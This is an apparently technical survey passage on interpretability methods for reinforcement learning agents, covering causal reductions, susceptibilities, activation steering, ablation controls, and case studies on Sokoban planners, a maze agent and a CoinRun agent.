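In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added small Gaussian noise to an agent's actions, rather than its features, before each action took effect, and measured the total reward. One slope per timestep would have been hard to interpret, so they learned a causal model with only two variables, a cause *Z* and the reward *Y*, where *Y* equals a constant times *Z* plus noise.

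Two learned functions connect this small model to the rollouts. The first, τ, computes *Z* from the states and actions of a whole rollout. The second, ω, computes how far a given set of shifts should move *Z*. One way to work out the effect of some shifts is to apply them in the real environment and compute *Z* and *Y* from the resulting rollouts. The other is to move *Z* in the small model by the amount that ω computes. Training adjusts the functions until the two methods give similar distributions, a property the researchers call interventional consistency.

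To keep τ readable, the researchers built it as a sum of separate curves, one for each variable at each timestep. An analyst can plot these curves as a heat map showing which values, at which timesteps, go with higher reward. For systems in which the noise and the shifts add to the variables, they prove that any exact match is unique up to scale and offset. But the proof assumes shifts of every possible size, and they suspect that a limited range would leave infinitely many solutions to the main training objective. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the distribution of *Z* close to a bell curve. In tests on artificial systems, the penalty helped most when the shifts were small compared with the system's noise.

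The first real task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. One policy earned more reward when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting positions were random, so the difference reflected a bias in the policy. An earlier version of the method that used linear functions missed this bias. For a second policy, ω showed that more negative torque would help, especially late in the period when the researchers applied shifts. This policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then swung it through a full turn to recover.

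The second task was a simulation of a robot arm that returns table tennis balls. The arm received more reward when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and less when it swung forward too early. Balls towards the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced near the net were harder to return. Of 400 missed balls, more passed above the racket than below it and more passed on the outer side, which fits this pattern.

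Only the actions received random shifts, so the causal evidence is stronger for ω than for the parts of τ that describe states. A state and the reward could in principle share a common cause, but this is a minor concern for the ball's path, which the robot can't affect until it hits the ball.

Kekić and colleagues chose the noise size, σ, by plotting average reward against it and stopping where the reward began to fall markedly. For each policy, they ran 100,000 sets of shifts with 100 episodes each, which took about 150 processor core-hours for a pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. The results show which behaviour matters but not which internal feature produces it. An analyst could shift hidden-state features in the same way, but they did not try this. For agents with discrete actions, they suggest perturbing the continuous values from which the policy samples, which in CoinRun would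 be the logits.

### Susceptibilities

Random variation in the weights can also show how part of a network would respond if the training problem changed slightly. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced measures of this response, called susceptibilities, for language models. In a small two-layer model, susceptibilities separated the induction heads from other attention heads. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents.

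The regret *G*(*w*) of an agent with weights *w* is the best achievable average return minus the agent's own. The method considers many possible settings of the weights near the trained ones, and gives higher probability to those with lower regret:

$$p(w) \propto e^{-n\beta G(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

Here *n* plays the role of the number of rollouts seen in training, β adjusts how strongly regret counts, and φ keeps the weights near their trained values. This distribution is a kind of Bayesian posterior. Now suppose that the training problem changes slightly, for example because one starting position becomes more common, and the regret becomes *G* + *h*Δ*G*. The posterior average of any quantity *O*(*w*) that does not itself depend on *h* is then

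$$\langle O\rangle_h = \frac{\int O\, e^{-n\beta(G + h\Delta G)}\,\varphi\, dw}{\int e^{-n\beta(G + h\Delta G)}\,\varphi\, dw} .$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to *h* brings down a factor of −*n*βΔ*G*. At *h* = 0, the quotient rule gives

$$\frac{d\langle O\rangle_h}{dh}\bigg|_{h=0} = -n\beta\big(\langle O\,\Delta G\rangle - \langle O\rangle\langle \Delta G\rangle\big) = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O, \Delta G).$$

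The susceptibility is this response divided by *n*β, or simply −Cov(*O*, Δ*G*).

The identity is easy to check for a network with one weight. Let *G* = *w*²/2 and ignore φ, so *w* has mean 0 and variance 1/(*n*β). If Δ*G* = −*w*, the changed regret is *w*²/2 − *hw*, which is lowest at *w* = *h*, so the average weight should move by 1 per unit of *h*. The covariance of *w* with −*w* is −1/(*n*β), and multiplying it by −*n*β also gives 1.

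Susceptibilities can be estimated without retraining the agent or drawing new weights for each change to the problem. Elliott and colleagues sampled weights by starting from the trained agent, following the gradient of the regret, and adding noise at every step, then evaluated each changed problem on those same samples. For *O*, they used the increase in regret when only one component's weights vary. Roughly, the susceptibility is positive if making a starting position more common would increase the component's effective complexity, and negative if it would reduce that complexity.

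A susceptibility describes how a whole component's weights would respond to a different mix of training levels. It can't show that one activation drives another in a given frame, such as that a saw feature raises the jump logit at timestep 20. Gradients and patches test this by holding the weights fixed and changing an activation.

### A mouse, some cheese and six components

The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid and gets a larger reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and at a random position in the rest. The researchers divided the network, which has about 197,000 weights, into six components: three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the final policy layer.

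Training went through three phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability whatever it observed. In the second, it headed for the top-left corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. In the third, it went straight to the cheese wherever it was.

Susceptibilities in the first phase came almost entirely from the later layers, and the convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2% of their variance. The susceptibilities already separated levels where moving up and left could reach the cheese from most of the other levels, even though the mouse ignored its observations at this stage and so no visual feature could have been driving its actions.

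The convolutional blocks dominated from the second phase on. At the start of the third phase, the starting positions split into two clusters, one with the positions below or to the right of the cheese, which the corner-seeking policy had already handled, and one with the rest. The researchers suggest that the network used a simpler procedure for the first cluster. The spread of the susceptibilities then shrank by an average factor of about 7 during that phase, although the mouse's behaviour barely changed.

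To check whether the clusters reflected a real difference in computation, they used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a layer's activations. They recorded the activations for a level and for its mirror image, with the cheese on the opposite side of the mouse. Then they added *s* times the difference (mirrored minus original) to the original activations and looked for the smallest *s* at which the mouse's preferred move was no longer towards the cheese. At *s* = 1, this is the same as patching in the whole layer from the mirrored level.

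They first ran this test on agents whose cheese was always at a random position. In 80 of 101 training runs, the susceptibilities singled out one or two of the four directions from cheese to mouse, and 79 of these runs gave usable measurements. In the second fully connected layer, the singled-out directions needed an *s* 0.076 larger on average, and the difference was positive in 76% of runs. The effect was also clear in the two layers before it, but absent in the second convolutional block and slightly reversed in the first block.

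The steering results agreed only partly with the susceptibilities. In another group of agents, levels with the mouse to the right of the cheese or below it were harder to steer even in runs where the susceptibilities had not singled out those directions. If this asymmetry came from a simple procedure inherited from the corner-seeking phase, agents that skipped that phase should have shown less of it, but they showed more. By the end of training, the susceptibilities of the agents with randomly placed cheese singled out directions in only 2 of 97 runs, while the difference in steering persisted. Steering evidently depends on something about the network that susceptibilities capture only in part.

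Another experiment suits the method better because it changed the training problem itself. In the first phase, a few levels near the top-left corner stood out, such as those with the mouse on the top row and the cheese just below the corner. Removing these levels from training cut the share of runs that reached the third phase from 91.4% to 67.0%, while removing the matching levels at the opposite corner cut it to 89.0%. This is probably because, in the top-left levels, a mouse heading for the corner ends up one step from the cheese, so a chance move can teach it to leave its usual path.

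This result matters because the covariance identity describes a Bayesian posterior, but the agent learned by following policy gradients, so the identity isn't guaranteed to predict the effects of retraining. The theory also assumes that an optimal policy always obtains the best possible return, which rules out most environments with random events.

The method takes a lot of computation even for a small agent. To analyze one stage of training, the standard procedure runs 35 sampling chains, five for each component and five for the whole network. This takes about 17 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 4 hours to train the agent. The researchers could also compute regret exactly because the gridworld is small. For most games, an analyst would have to estimate regret from new rollouts for every sampled set of weights.

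## Confirming a pathway by changing the agent

Correlations and gradients give an analyst a short list of claims, for example, that a saw feature in the hidden state makes the agent jump. To confirm a claim, the analyst changes the feature while the agent runs in its real environment and records what the agent does.

### Predicting the behaviour

The prediction the analyst writes down beforehand should now be about behaviour, because a real effect on a logit can leave the agent's play almost unchanged. Suppose the saw feature adds 1.5 to the jump logit, and the only other action is walking on. If the jump logit is 4 points above the walking logit, removing the feature lowers the probability of a jump from 98% to 92%. If it is only 1 point above, the probability falls from 73% to 38%.

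For a recurrent agent, we might predict that removing the memory feature at timestep 17 will make the agent hit the saw in at least 40% of the levels where an enemy covers it, and will raise deaths in chasms by no more than 5 percentage points. The limit on chasm deaths helps rule out general damage to the agent, which would also make it hit saws.

### Choosing the change

In this table, *h* is the vector of activations, *v* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and *h*·*v* is the activation along it. The vector *h*̃ holds the activations from another run, *u* is a second direction perpendicular to *v*, and *W* is the weight matrix of the layer that produces *h*.

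| Intervention | New value | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* | Whether the behaviour needs the feature |
| Patching | *h* + (*h*̃·*v* − *h*·*v*)*v* | Whether the feature carries the difference between two situations |
| Swapping | *h* + (*h*·*u* − *h*·*v*)(*v* − *u*) | Whether the agent uses *u* and *v* to tell two things apart |
| Steering | *h* + α*v* | Whether the feature is enough to produce the behaviour |
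| Editing weights | *W* − *vv*ᵀ*W* | The same as ablation, but at every timestep |

In the earlier two-neuron example, a saw produced the activations (0.8, 0.6) and a box produced (0.6, −0.8). Swapping those two directions turns a saw's activations into exactly those of a box. The agent should then land on saws and avoid boxes, and a damaged agent is unlikely to do both.

The CoinRun draft makes its swaps by editing the weights. An edit to the weights lasts for the whole run and needs no extra code while the agent plays. An edit to the activations can be limited to one timestep, so it is better for testing when a feature matters.

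### The comparison runs

The edited agent should play the same levels as the unedited one, with the same random seeds. Suppose the unedited agent survives 140 of 200 levels and the edited agent survives 114. Treating these as two separate samples gives the difference of 13 percentage points a standard error of 4.8 points. If the analyst instead compares the agents level by level and finds that the outcome changed from survival to death on 30 levels and from death to survival on 4, the standard error is only 2.8 points.

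The unedited run should also go through the editing code, which should write back the values it read unchanged. If the agent's play changes at all, the code has a bug.

A second comparison uses random directions of the same length. One random direction isn't enough, because some happen to affect the behaviour and most don't. In a layer with 32 channels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with the feature's direction, so it moves the feature less than a fifth as much as the real edit does. Matching only the length can also mislead. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the saw direction and 0.2 along a random one, a push of length 4 is an ordinary fluctuation along the first (2 standard deviations) and an extreme one along the second (20). A version that matches the number of standard deviations is therefore also useful.

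The third comparison is an edit with the wrong target, such as the direction for enemies, the saw direction at the wrong square, or the right edit at the wrong time. This is usually the hardest control to pass, because the edit is still along a direction the agent uses.

### Dose, selectivity and unfamiliar activations

An analyst who steers a feature should try edits of several sizes within its normal range, such as half, one and two standard deviations, and plot the effects. An effect that appears only at ten standard deviations is weak evidence about ordinary play. The effect does not always grow steadily with the size of the edit. For example, the earlier feature for nearness to a saw raised the jump logit most at half the feature's maximum.

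Selectivity is how much more an edit changes the predicted behaviour than other behaviour. Suppose an edit cuts the agent's rate of jumping over saws from 95% to 20% and over chasms from 95% to 90%. The difference between the two drops, 70 percentage points, measures the effect specific to saws. If both rates fell to 20%, the edit would have reduced jumping in general.

Large ablations often fail this test. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of their Sokoban network with their mean values. Replacing the forget gate, which controls how much old memory a layer keeps, lowered the share of levels solved by 2.7%. When they replaced the hidden state or any of the three other gates, the agent solved no levels. This shows that the forget gate matters little, but for the other parts it shows only that the network can't run without them.

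An edit can also create activations that the agent never produces, even when every single number looks normal. Suppose two neurons have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.95. A distance that takes the correlation into account is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The state (1, 1) is about 1.0 from the mean. Flipping the second neuron gives (1, −1), which is about 6.3 from the mean, although −1 is an ordinary value for that neuron. The agent's reaction to such a state may be unrelated to what the neuron does in play. Patching in values from a similar recorded frame and letting the network recompute what it can both reduce the problem. The analyst should compare the distance *d* for edited states with its range in recorded ones.

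### Features that can replace each other

An analyst who ablates features one at a time can miss redundant ones, as with the two features that saturated an output together. If *y* = max(*a*, *b*) and *a* = *b* = 1, removing either feature alone doesn't change *y*, but removing both lowers it by 1.

In the max example, restoring either feature when both are at 0 raises *y* to 1, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. For *y* = min(*a*, *b*), removing either feature lowers *y* by 1, but restoring one of them alone does nothing. Running both kinds of test therefore distinguishes the two cases. To divide the credit in the max example, the analyst can average each feature's effect over the two orders of removal. The effect is 0 if the feature is removed first and 1 if it is removed second, so each feature gets 0.5.

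A backup feature can also stay inactive until something removes the main feature. Suppose the main feature is *a*, the backup is *b* = max(0, 1 − *a*), and *y* = *a* + *b*. In ordinary play *a* = 1, so *b* = 0 and *y* = 1. Setting *a* to 0 raises *b* to 1, so *y* stays at 1. A search of recorded rollouts would never find *b*, because it is always zero there. If the analyst removes *a* but holds *b* at its recorded value of 0, *y* falls to 0, which shows the direct contribution of *a*.

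Testing all pairs soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. It takes less work to remove every feature with the same label at once, then restore them one at a time.

The Sokoban network has up to six channels for each direction in which a box can move, but they don't seem to be redundant in this way. Disabling the long-term memory of 37 of its 59 plan channels (63%) caused 72% of the damage of disabling all 59, so the rest did not make up for the loss. Taufeeque and colleagues found two reasons for having several channels per direction. Each convolution moves information by only one square, so copies in several layers let a plan grow by several squares in one timestep. Some channels also hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead while others hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, which matters when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions.

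### An edit that launches a trajectory

Almost any large edit to an agent's internal state changes its next action, so a change in what happens afterward is better evidence. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) required that a single edit start the intended trajectory and that the network then continue it without further edits. They studied a learned simulator that predicts how two discs move and collide, and they edited its 192-number hidden state to represent a change in one disc's velocity.

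They first gave the simulator the new velocity as an ordinary observation and checked that it predicted the right trajectory. If it couldn't, a failed edit to the hidden state would be uninformative. Then they recorded how the new velocity changed the hidden state in 1,024 training cases and extracted the main directions of change. They used a linear formula to predict how far to move along each direction, given the discs' current state and the requested velocity. At test time, they edited the hidden state once and let the simulator run for 12 steps with no observations or further edits.

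Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number tested that worked in at least two of three simulators. Liu and Chen then fixed all their settings and trained three new simulators. In two of them, the edits passed in scenes both with and without collisions. In the third, they passed with collisions but failed without them, reproducing the intended trajectory in only 71.1% of cases. Random edits of the same size failed in all three, and edits for the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended result.

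The controls were useful when Liu and Chen tried to edit a disc's position in three simulators. In all three, the trajectory met the accuracy standard with the intended edit, but also with a random edit and with no edit. None of the simulators passed the specificity test. The shifts may have been too small to push an unedited trajectory outside the permitted error.

The effect of a velocity edit also spread quickly. Liu and Chen estimated that less than 3% of its strength remained in the four edited directions after one step. An edit may therefore still have an effect elsewhere after the edited feature returns to its old value.

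The simulator predicts motion but does not choose actions. In CoinRun, an equivalent test would be to write a saw into the agent's memory once, at timestep 17, with no saw in the level. To pass, the agent would have to keep running, jump at about timestep 20, then land and continue as usual. A jump at timestep 17 would not count.

### When to draw no conclusion

If an edit has no effect, the feature might do nothing, or the edit might not have worked. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran into this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, which studies language models that reason in writing before they answer. Their probes could often identify which candidate answer a model was about to mention. To test whether this information controlled the text, they moved the hidden state by 0.4 times its length in the direction that most shifted a probe's prediction toward a different candidate.

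Before looking at the main result, Han and colleagues tested steering where it was most likely to work, at the position where the model writes its final answer. It changed the answer in 0 of 400 cases. The editing code was running, since the same method changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at other positions. Replaying the text without an edit reproduced the next mention 99.75% of the time. Han and colleagues had decided beforehand that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion either way.

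A similar check for CoinRun would be to push the last hidden layer's activations along the weights of the jump logit. A large enough push has to produce a jump. If the agent keeps walking, the push may be too weak, or the code may be editing the wrong layer or timestep.

After the failure, Han and colleagues tried a cruder edit. They replaced the whole state in one layer with the state from just before the same text mentioned another candidate. The model then mentioned that candidate in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% when it was noise of the same size. They note that this result is largely expected, because the state just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to write it. Likewise, copying an agent's entire hidden state from the moment before a jump would probably make it jump, whichever features are responsible.

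The final answer changed in 0.5% of these cases, compared with 0.3% without an edit. Han and colleagues don't conclude that the swap has no effect on the answer, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

### Planned moves in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues chose two concepts before looking inside their agent. Sokoban changes one square at a time, so they expected a planning agent to represent its future separately for each square. For each square, one concept was the agent's next step onto it, and the other was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

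The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 channels for every square of an 8-by-8 board, and it updates all three layers three times per move. Each probe had 160 weights and used one layer's 32 numbers for a square to choose among up, down, left, right and never. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more. A probe that always answered "never" would be right for most squares, so they scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes.

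Probes on the agent's memory scored far higher than probes on the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input greatly improved the board probes but barely improved the memory probes. This suggests that the agent stores information about each square's future at the matching position in its memory. The scores also rose when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave it 15 extra updates, so its stored plan better matched what it would later do.

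In the causal test, vectors for "never" on a short route sent the agent the long way round. The researchers also ran the test with the box probe's vectors, on levels where a box had a short and a long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
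|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well at changing the agent's route. Their five success rates had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one random set must have sent the agent the long way in more than two-thirds of the levels. This is possibly because there were only two routes, so anything that made the short one look blocked could count as a success. The result for boxes in layer 3 is better evidence, despite its lower success rate, because random vectors almost never produced it.

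The 200 levels of each kind were 25 designs in eight rotated or mirrored versions, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate designs would. The experiment shows that the agent acts on the plan in its memory. It doesn't show that the agent would keep an edited plan by itself, which Liu and Chen's standard requires, because the researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step. Adding "never" to squares on neither route would have been a useful wrong-target control.

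The researchers also saved the agent every million steps during early training. The versions with better probe scores improved more when given extra time to compute. This fits the claim that the agent plans with these concepts, but it is weak evidence on its own because many abilities improve together during training.

### Reading a planner from its weights

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another Sokoban agent of the same design and found that single channels already encoded future moves, so they didn't need probes. They first checked their channel labels by correlation. For the box-movement channels, a regression on the current board and the future moves of the agent and boxes predicted activations with a correlation of 0.66, compared with less than 0.20 for a regression on the current board alone.

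Next, they edited the channels on 10,000 recorded moves to try to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, and editing along a probe for box movement succeeded 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movement, editing the channels succeeded 53.2% of the time and editing along the probe 20.7%. The researchers attribute the probes' lower success rates to the weight they also give to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent channels had a lower success rate than the box channels because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

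Four channels that hold the next action had the highest score, 99.7%. These channels feed the layers that choose the action, so an edit there is almost certain to work. The score confirms their labels but is little evidence about planning.

The weights between channels explain how the plan grows. Each kernel, a 3-by-3 grid of weights, connects a channel to the same or another channel on neighbouring squares. Some kernels copy a planned move one square further in the same direction. They do this forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until the two halves meet. The kernels that start a turn are weaker, so the plan goes straight where it can. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two directions are active on the same square, each inhibits the other until only the stronger one remains.

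The researchers tested several of these claims by intervention:

- **Competition:** In a level with two equally good routes, one normally wins within two steps. After the researchers zeroed the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.
- **Erasing blocked routes:** They made the negative activations positive in cases from 512 levels where a planned move was about to fade. This kept the move in the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They think the second figure is lower because negative values in short-term channels also have other uses.
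- **Choosing a route:** They suspected that the agent takes the route that connects first, which is usually but not always the shorter one. They wrote two unfinished routes into its starting memory, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from the target. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares from the target instead, it took the shorter one.

The tests of competition and route choice each used a single constructed level. They are still informative because the researchers predicted each result from the weights. A damaged network would be unlikely to choose the longer route in one case and the shorter route in the other.

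A final test scales the agent's weights, and its result depends on the scaling factor. The agent was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and its plans faded before reaching the target on much larger ones. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, up from 15 by 15. Scaling all the network's weights, or only the plan channels' kernels, worked less well. On a 40-by-40 level, a factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop. However, the paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved a level of this size, while its appendix gives 1.2.

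The researchers trained four more networks from different random seeds and found the same kinds of channels and kernels in them. This makes the mechanism unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although the causal tests come from the original network.

### The memory of a maze

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li and colleagues tested a finding from canonical correlation analysis. Their agents played the same level repeatedly, keeping their memory between attempts, until both their route and their hidden state settled into a loop. The researchers compared each loop's average hidden state with a map of the route, and the first ten correlations were all above 0.7. As a control, they built random hidden states that would produce the same actions. The correlations for these dropped sharply after the first three.

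The causal test used an agent that sees only a 3-by-3 window of a 10-by-10 maze. The agent typically needs about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on the best route, but it needed only about 50 when the researchers started it with the hidden state of an already adapted agent. They then converted the adapted state into the canonical dimensions, replaced some of them with noise and converted it back. The agent still needed about 50 steps when only the most correlated dimensions were left intact, but about 250 when only those dimensions were randomised.

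The design is strong because the researchers tested whether the dimensions were sufficient and whether they were necessary. They made each edit once, and the agent then followed a whole route in the real maze. An agent with the top dimensions randomised was no slower than one starting from scratch, so randomising them removed what the agent had learned about the maze without damaging its ability to explore.

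Li and colleagues conclude that the uncorrelated dimensions are irrelevant to this task. The test covers one type of agent in one type of maze, and the paper doesn't state how many dimensions counted as the top ones. It also lacks a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions, which leaves open the possibility that the top dimensions matter partly because noise in them changes the hidden state more. Scaling the noise to change the hidden state by the same amount in both conditions would settle this.

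### What gradients would have added

None of these three agent studies used gradients to choose what to edit. Bush and colleagues say they avoided attribution because it can depend on subjective interpretation, citing Atrey and colleagues on saliency maps. That objection is much weaker for a labelled internal direction. Their probes gave ten vectors for each of 64 squares in three layers, or 1,920 possible single edits per frame. One backward pass would have estimated each edit's effect on the next action and could have shown which squares and layers mattered most. It would not have predicted the route over a whole episode, which also depends on the environment.

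Gradients might also have improved the probes' directions. If a probe gives weight to a channel that only correlates with the plan, the gradient for that channel should be close to zero. Dropping such channels before the edit might have narrowed the gap that Taufeeque and colleagues found between probes and channels.

Using gradients to test the 96 channels would have saved little, since ablating each one separately takes little compute in a network of this size. Gradients would have helped more with the links between channels. With 32 channels per layer, two sources of hidden-state input and four gates, the three layers contain 24,576 kernels. Edge attribution could have ranked all of these in a few passes and shown whether the researchers' account missed important ones. It could also have suggested which of the 21 unlabelled channels deserved a closer look.

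In the maze study, using gradients to rank the canonical dimensions one by one might have given the wrong answer. Li and colleagues showed that small disturbances to a trained agent die out as it returns to its loop. If a disturbance shrinks by 5% per step, less than 8% of it remains after 50 steps, so a gradient over that period would be small. A gradient also describes only what happens near the current loop, whereas replacing the whole memory can move the agent to a different one.

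## The whole procedure on one agent that plays CoinRun

The Sokoban and maze studies went straight from correlations to interventions. Hilton and colleagues used gradients between those two steps, and their *Understanding RL Vision* is the best-documented example of the whole procedure. They also published the network's weights, so other researchers could run the network on levels the original study had not tried.

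### The agent

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. A program generates each level from a seed, and the agent gets a reward only for collecting the coin. Apart from discounting, the agent's value estimate is therefore its estimated probability of finishing the level.

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for about 2 billion timesteps with PPO, an algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The last layer computes both the value and the policy's nine logits from the same 512 activations. The network has no memory, so the game shows the figure's horizontal and vertical speed as two grey squares in the top-left corner of each image. After training, the agent fails about 1 level in 200.

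The researchers designed the network to be easy to interpret. They used 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 and removed the connections that let information skip a layer. Using fewer layers seemed to help most, because it concentrated the features for objects in the third convolutional layer, which they call 2b. Agents built without this aim may be harder to analyse.

### Labelling the features

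For the correlational step, Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames, spaced well apart, from the agent's play. They arranged the activations of layer 2b in a matrix with one column for each of the layer's 32 channels and one row for each position in each frame. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the 32 channels to 16 directions, most of them close to a single channel.

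They labelled each direction by hand, using the image patches that activated it most strongly. Some labels are simple, such as "Coin" and "Buzzsaw obstacle", but others are less certain, and one ends in a question mark. The researchers had also tried to generate images that activate a feature, starting from random noise and following the gradient. For layer 2b this produced only clouds of colour, even after they retrained the agent on a version of the game with more varied graphics.

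Labels based on a feature's strongest examples can be too narrow. The strongest examples for "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" all contain a buzzsaw, but during play the feature often responds to platforms without one. A buzzsaw may add just enough activation to put a patch among the strongest examples. Also looking at a random sample of moderate activations would expose this kind of error.

A feature's label can also be accurate in only one part of the screen. Hilton and colleagues looked for the strongest example at each screen position and found that the coin feature also responds to the speed square in the top-left corner when the figure runs right at full speed.

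### Tracing the value estimate

Let *A*(*x*) be the activations of layer 2b for an image *x*, and let *F* be the part of the network that computes the value from them, so that *V*(*x*) = *F*(*A*(*x*)). The researchers used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero:

$$\text{scores}(x) = \left[\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha\right] \odot A(x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, which gives one score for each channel at each position. Repeating the factorisation on these scores gave the features used in the rest of the study. The article concentrates on the value function, but replacing *F* with the part of the network that computes a logit would explain the policy instead.

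The scores were easy to read because few were large. In one frame, ten combinations of feature and position accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute score. The researchers think this may be because the network recognises objects from small groups of pixels.

The researchers used the scores to examine some of the agent's failures. In one, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made the figure step off a box and onto an enemy. In another, the figure's landing platform moved below the edge of the screen, and the figure didn't travel far enough to reach it. The agent's lack of memory and unlucky random choices of action often contributed to failures. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers picked the cases by hand. Rewinding the level and keeping the platform in view would test the explanation for the second failure.

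To find errors in the value function, they looked for timesteps with an unusually high or low advantage. They estimated the advantage by adding up later surprises in the value estimate, with less weight on more distant ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \big(r_{t+k} + \gamma V_{t+k+1} - V_{t+k}\big), \qquad \gamma = 0.999,\ \lambda = 0.95$$

If the value is 98% in one frame and 95% in the next, with no reward in between, the first term is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98 ≈ −0.03.

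This search found two frames in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one timestep because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In the other, described earlier, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the figure as if it were a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but it contributed less to the drop.

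These explanations are based on gradients, but they would be simple to test directly because the network takes only one image as input. If the yellow-brown shape caused the jump, painting over it should bring the value back to about 95%.

### Removing a feature from the weights

For the intervention, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard. They ablated the feature as in the weight edit described earlier, but changed the next convolutional layer, which receives the feature, instead of the one that produces it. Because the feature's direction is close to a single channel, the edit roughly amounts to setting that channel's 800 outgoing weights to zero.

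They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character hit when it failed. The table gives the percentage of levels lost to each cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
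| Unedited, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature raised buzzsaw failures from 37 levels to 1,276, while all other failures fell from 36 to 29. General damage to the network would have raised the other failures too. Each edit also serves as a control for the other, showing what happens when the wrong feature is removed. Removing the enemy feature, for example, only changed buzzsaw failures from 37 to 36. The study did not test edits along random directions, but it would be surprising if a random edit caused failures only at buzzsaws.

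The last row of the table shows how much of the agent's ability to avoid saws depends on this feature. Making the saws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by 31.83 percentage points, and removing the feature raised them by 12.39 points, or 39% as much. The feature helps the agent avoid saws, but without it, the agent must still be detecting many of them in another way.

The remaining information has to pass through other directions in layer 2b, because no connection skips that layer. The "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" direction is an obvious candidate. The researchers repeated the edit, but they couldn't get more than about 50% of the effect of making the saws invisible without harming the agent's other abilities. One would expect this if the remaining directions carry information about both saws and other things, such as platforms.

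The edit for left-moving enemies was less selective. Failures caused by these enemies rose from 16 levels to 469, but failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 to 97, an increase far too large to be chance. The article describes both edits as having no measurable effect on other abilities, and notes that enemies can change direction. An enemy might go undetected while moving left, then turn around before the collision. The feature might also respond weakly to enemies moving right. Recording each enemy's direction when it first appears would help tell these explanations apart. The researchers did not test invisible enemies, so it is unclear how much of the agent's ability to avoid enemies the edit removed.

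The scores explained the value function, which plays no part in choosing actions after training, so a feature could lower the value estimate without affecting the policy. The edits showed that the buzzsaw and enemy features do affect the agent's actions, but Hilton and colleagues did not publish a similar test for the coin feature.

### Whether varied levels make features clearer

Layer 2b was much easier to interpret than the other convolutional layers. It detects objects, and their arrangement is what changes from one CoinRun level to the next. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed to have memorised combinations of colours. The game's rules are also few and fixed, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

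This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that features at a given level, such as objects or visual patterns, usually become interpretable if and only if the training data is varied enough at that level. They reason that a network trained on too little variety can memorise instead of learning features that work in new situations.

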